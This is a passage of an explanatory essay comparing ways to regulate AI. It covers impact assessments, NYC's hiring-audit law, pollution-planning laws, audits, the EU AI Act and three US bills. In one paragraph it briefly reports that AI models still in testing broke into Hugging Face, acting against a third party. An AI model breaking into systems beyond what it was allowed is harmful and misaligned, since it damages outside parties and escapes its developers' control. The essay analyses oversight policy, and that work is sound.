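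American environmental review has the same limit. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in a national forest argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the entire local mule deer herd to disappear. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court also told judges to defer to agencies on what a review must cover.

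A review can still change a decision. The agency has to publish its findings, which gives opponents evidence to use in the press or under other laws, and a lawsuit over a sloppy review can delay a project for years. In the earlier model, both raise *c*, the cost of going ahead over objections, for good projects as well as bad ones.

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) likens environmental review to newer rules that require private companies to plan how they will reduce a risk. A plan has less force if the company may keep it private, because outsiders cannot use it.

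### How a duty becomes a form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without spelling out how employers should comply. Employers wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and created complaint procedures. Their lawyers and personnel staff promoted these measures as legal requirements, and judges increasingly treated them as evidence that an employer had complied.

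Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the companies that a law governs end up deciding what it means. This goes further than decoupling, because the government also comes to accept the structures as compliance. For example, since 1998 an employer has sometimes been able to defeat a harassment claim by showing that it had a reasonable complaints procedure that the employee unreasonably failed to use. An employee who distrusted the procedure may find it hard to persuade a court that avoiding it was reasonable.

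Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, applied the theory to technology companies in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Bednarz and Zalnieriute complain that compliance staff reduce legal safeguards to checklists, and Waldman found that software vendors help reduce privacy law to checklists too. For example, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy controls every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers judged those controls effective for a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. The Commission nevertheless imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in 2019.

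The theory explains how compliance can become empty better than it predicts how often it will. Economists credit the Civil Rights Act with real gains in Black Americans' jobs and pay, especially in the South, during the same years that employers were writing compliance policies. But that law banned discrimination outright, so employees could sue over the result as well as over a failure to follow procedure.

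Many proposals for AI rely on an impact assessment, a document in which a company predicts the harm its system might do and explains how it will reduce it. European data protection law already requires one for risky uses of personal data. Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), distinguishes two purposes for these assessments, which are to make companies think about harm while a product is still easy to change and to create records that legislators can learn from. Selbst expects companies' incentives to weaken the early thinking, for much the same reasons Edelman gives, but he thinks the records could be worth having anyway.

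With Gianclaudio Malgieri, Margot Kaminski argued that European impact assessments could help explain automated decisions to the people they affect, and recommended involving outsiders and publishing more than the law requires. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), however, she warned that rules about managing risk tend to assume companies will use the technology. Bietti's objection to in-house ethics work therefore applies to assessments too: companies may never ask whether the police should have face recognition at all.

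### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The invented hiring tool shortlisted 40% of men and 31% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.775 (31 divided by 40). American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.775 and keep using the tool, although applicants might sue under other laws.

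In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit. The students had half an hour for each employer and often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use identical software even though only one of them needs an audit. An employer that has published nothing may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the study can't establish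 that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail to meet that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8.

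Hiding a bad audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single violation. For example, an employer that thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that full amount faces an expected fine of about $11,000. If publishing the audit would raise its chance of losing a $5 million discrimination suit by one percentage point, publishing would add $50,000 in expected costs.

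The city did little to change that calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's audit of the law's first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge, relied on complaints, but 75% of the calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline to file complaints never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

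Enforcement may now improve. Sam Levine became the agency's commissioner in early 2026, and the agency has gained money, staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Tougher enforcement should produce more audit reports than the 44 that Gerchick et al. (2025) could find in November 2024, but it would not stop an employer from using a biased tool.

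Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law also led some employers to stop using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants are better off depends on how biased the managers who now read their applications are, and no law requires anyone to audit those managers. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the published audits cannot show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

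### Factories that had to write a plan

The best evidence that a procedural law can work comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to track their use of certain toxic chemicals and look for ways to use and release less. Each factory had to review its production and set its own goals, but the laws did not specify how much it could release or what equipment to install.

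Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 factories in states with and without planning laws. Factories that had to plan reduced their total toxic releases by more than the others, and were more likely to have changed their production to create less pollution.

It is difficult to compare states with and without planning laws. In *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book to which Bennear contributed, Speir notes that releases at first seemed to fall much faster in states with these laws, but that those states already had lower releases before the laws took effect. Bennear followed the same factories over time, which accounts for constant differences between states but can't completely rule out that the states that passed these laws were already improving faster.

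Another problem was that a factory had to report a chemical only if it used more than a set amount. With a threshold of 10,000 pounds a year, a factory that used 10,100 pounds of a solvent and released 2,000 would have to report. If it cut its use by 200 pounds, it would no longer have to report, and its recorded releases would fall from 2,000 pounds to zero. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report that behaviour around such thresholds may account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts.

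The benefits of planning may also come mainly in the first few years. Once a factory's managers have fixed the leaking valves and made other cheap improvements, the next reduction might require a new production line, which a duty to plan doesn't oblige them to buy.

Research on pulp mills suggests that planning can't replace legal limits on pollution. Robert Kagan, whose work Speir discusses, studied 14 mills in several countries. Mills run by the most committed environmentalists released a quarter to a third as much water pollution as those whose managers complied reluctantly. But the largest improvements over time came when governments tightened their limits, and even committed managers seldom went far beyond their competitors. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that planning rules deserve more use but are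 too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

### Why the plans did more than the audits

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Bennear measured pollution, while nobody has measured Local Law 144's effect on discrimination. Still, the laws differed in ways that probably mattered.

A factory often gains from a good plan. It has paid for the solvent that evaporates, so a manager who has to look for waste may find savings. In that case the law has not constrained the factory in the sense used here, although the neighbours still breathe cleaner air. By contrast, an employer that looks for bias may find grounds for a lawsuit against itself.

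The factory's managers also controlled the process they were planning, whereas most New York employers lease their hiring tools and can't see the training data or change the model. The city put the duty on employers because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

Outsiders could also check factories more easily. Factories reported releases in pounds to a public federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whereas New York has no central register of audits. A quantity threshold, though imperfect, is also harder to dispute than a judgement about how much weight a manager gives to a score. But records are useful only if somebody can verify them. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution that factories report, depending on whether regulators can check the figures.

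This suggests that a compulsory ethics review would do the most good where the company profits from finding the problem, or where someone else can see what it found. It would do the least good where the harm falls on outsiders and the evidence stays inside the company, as it usually does when outsiders are harmed.

### Bans, liability, licences and inspection

Other laws act on the decision itself. The product in the earlier model would earn $100 million and do $400 million of harm. A more useful product might earn $500 million and do the same harm. Society would gain only from the second, but a company that expects to pay for just 10% of the harm would want to release both.

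| Rule | Product earning $100m | Product earning $500m |
|---|---|---|
| The company must carry out a review costing $1m | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| A ban that the company obeys | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Liability for all the harm | Cancelled; it would lose $300m | Goes ahead and earns $100m |
| A licence from a regulator that knows the harm and the benefit | Refused | Approved |

Liability looks best here because the company makes the right choice in both cases without the regulator having to know anything. But in practice victims have to discover who harmed them and prove it, and a rejected job applicant usually can't. A company also can't pay for more harm than it is worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused a $3 trillion disaster, its shareholders would bear at most half the cost, so they might take a risk they would refuse if they had to pay for everything.

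Liability insurance can give insurers a reason to inspect the firms they cover. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,200 people on the Mississippi. According to Speir, an insurer soon began inspecting boilers before covering them and paid for research that led to safer designs. Nearly every American state now requires such inspections. The approach failed with some chemical risks because insurers thought the danger too uncertain to offer safer factories a discount, and the most serious risks from AI are even harder to price.

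An inspector's independence depends on who chooses and pays her. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't identify which mattered most, but it shows that inspection works better when the company doesn't control the inspector. Honest readings might have changed nothing if the factories hadn't also had a legal limit to meet.

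### The EU's mixture

The EU's AI Act contains both bans and procedural duties. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. A company cannot make these practices lawful by carrying out an assessment or setting up a committee. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

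The Act permits tools that rank job applicants but classes them as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties go further than New York's, and most fall on the company that builds the tool. But the Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable, and for hiring tools the developer makes that judgement, normally without an outside inspector.

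The Act also leaves room for what Edelman described. A company that follows approved technical standards is legally presumed to have complied, and people from industry help write those standards. But the Act as passed in 2024 would reduce the problem of null compliance. A developer who thinks a tool on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must document why and enter the tool in a public register, so the developer's silence would be easier to interpret.

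The timetable for the high-risk duties is less settled than the one for the bans. The duties for hiring tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026 under the 2024 text, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

### Three American proposals

The United States had no comparable federal law on 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals before Congress. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

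| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main control on releases | The government can block a dangerous model | A developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block them |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

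The FRONTIER Act is the most procedural of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its supporters. That version required risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports. The revised bill is much stronger than Local Law 144 because it would let the regulator block releases, though the regulator would have to decide case by case how much danger is too much.

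The MONITOR Act would establish a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues write would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Where a body has only the power to block a release, as OpenAI's safety committee does, the release goes ahead unless that body steps in, so delay helps the developer. Under licensing, by contrast, a developer would earn nothing from a new model until the regulator approved it, so it would have a reason to supply good evidence quickly.

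Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a much clearer claim against OpenAI. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or require a minimum of human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research.

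Its main weakness is timing. The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. Passage is also far from certain, although the draft has one Republican sponsor. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

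Companies are trying to influence these laws before they pass. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. This is one journalist's reading of a leaked draft. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups had asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards and to require independent audits.

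Some outside auditing may begin sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits may be unreliable, as pollution audits of factories in Gujarat were under the same arrangement.

### The case against fixed limits

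Limits can go out of date before they take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Under that chapter, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally capable model with less computing power and stay below the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but only after it notices that this is happening.

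Regulators also know less than companies do. Stavins and Miller report a model in which planning rules are likely to achieve a given reduction in risk more cheaply than other regulation under four conditions: companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, regulators would need a lot of information to write a standard, and the size of the risk is uncertain. Advanced AI meets all four. A regulator who set a detailed standard today for preventing the misuse of biology models could easily choose the wrong test and lead every company to prepare for it.

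A limit can also block a useful product. Suppose New York banned any hiring tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. If an auditor tested a fair tool that shortlists 40% of both sexes on only 100 women and 100 men, the tool would still fail about one time in ten by chance. Employers might then go back to managers whose bias nobody measures. Legislators could prevent most of these false failures by requiring a larger test.

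The objections are strongest against laws that dictate methods. A rule that limits the gap between the rates at which men and women are shortlisted leaves developers free to find new ways of meeting it, and it needn't change whenever the software does. But such a rule works only for harms that regulators can measure. They can count shortlisted applicants or pounds of solvent, but they have no agreed way to measure how much a chatbot adds to the risk of a biological attack. For that kind of danger, legislators have to choose between a crude limit and a licensing official's judgement, either of which may be wrong.

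Procedural duties can help by producing the information lawmakers need to set a limit. Selbst expects this benefit to survive even when companies treat assessments as paperwork. If New York wanted to set a minimum impact ratio, it could start from the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, but it would have to keep in mind that employers with bad results had good reason to keep theirs out of the sample.
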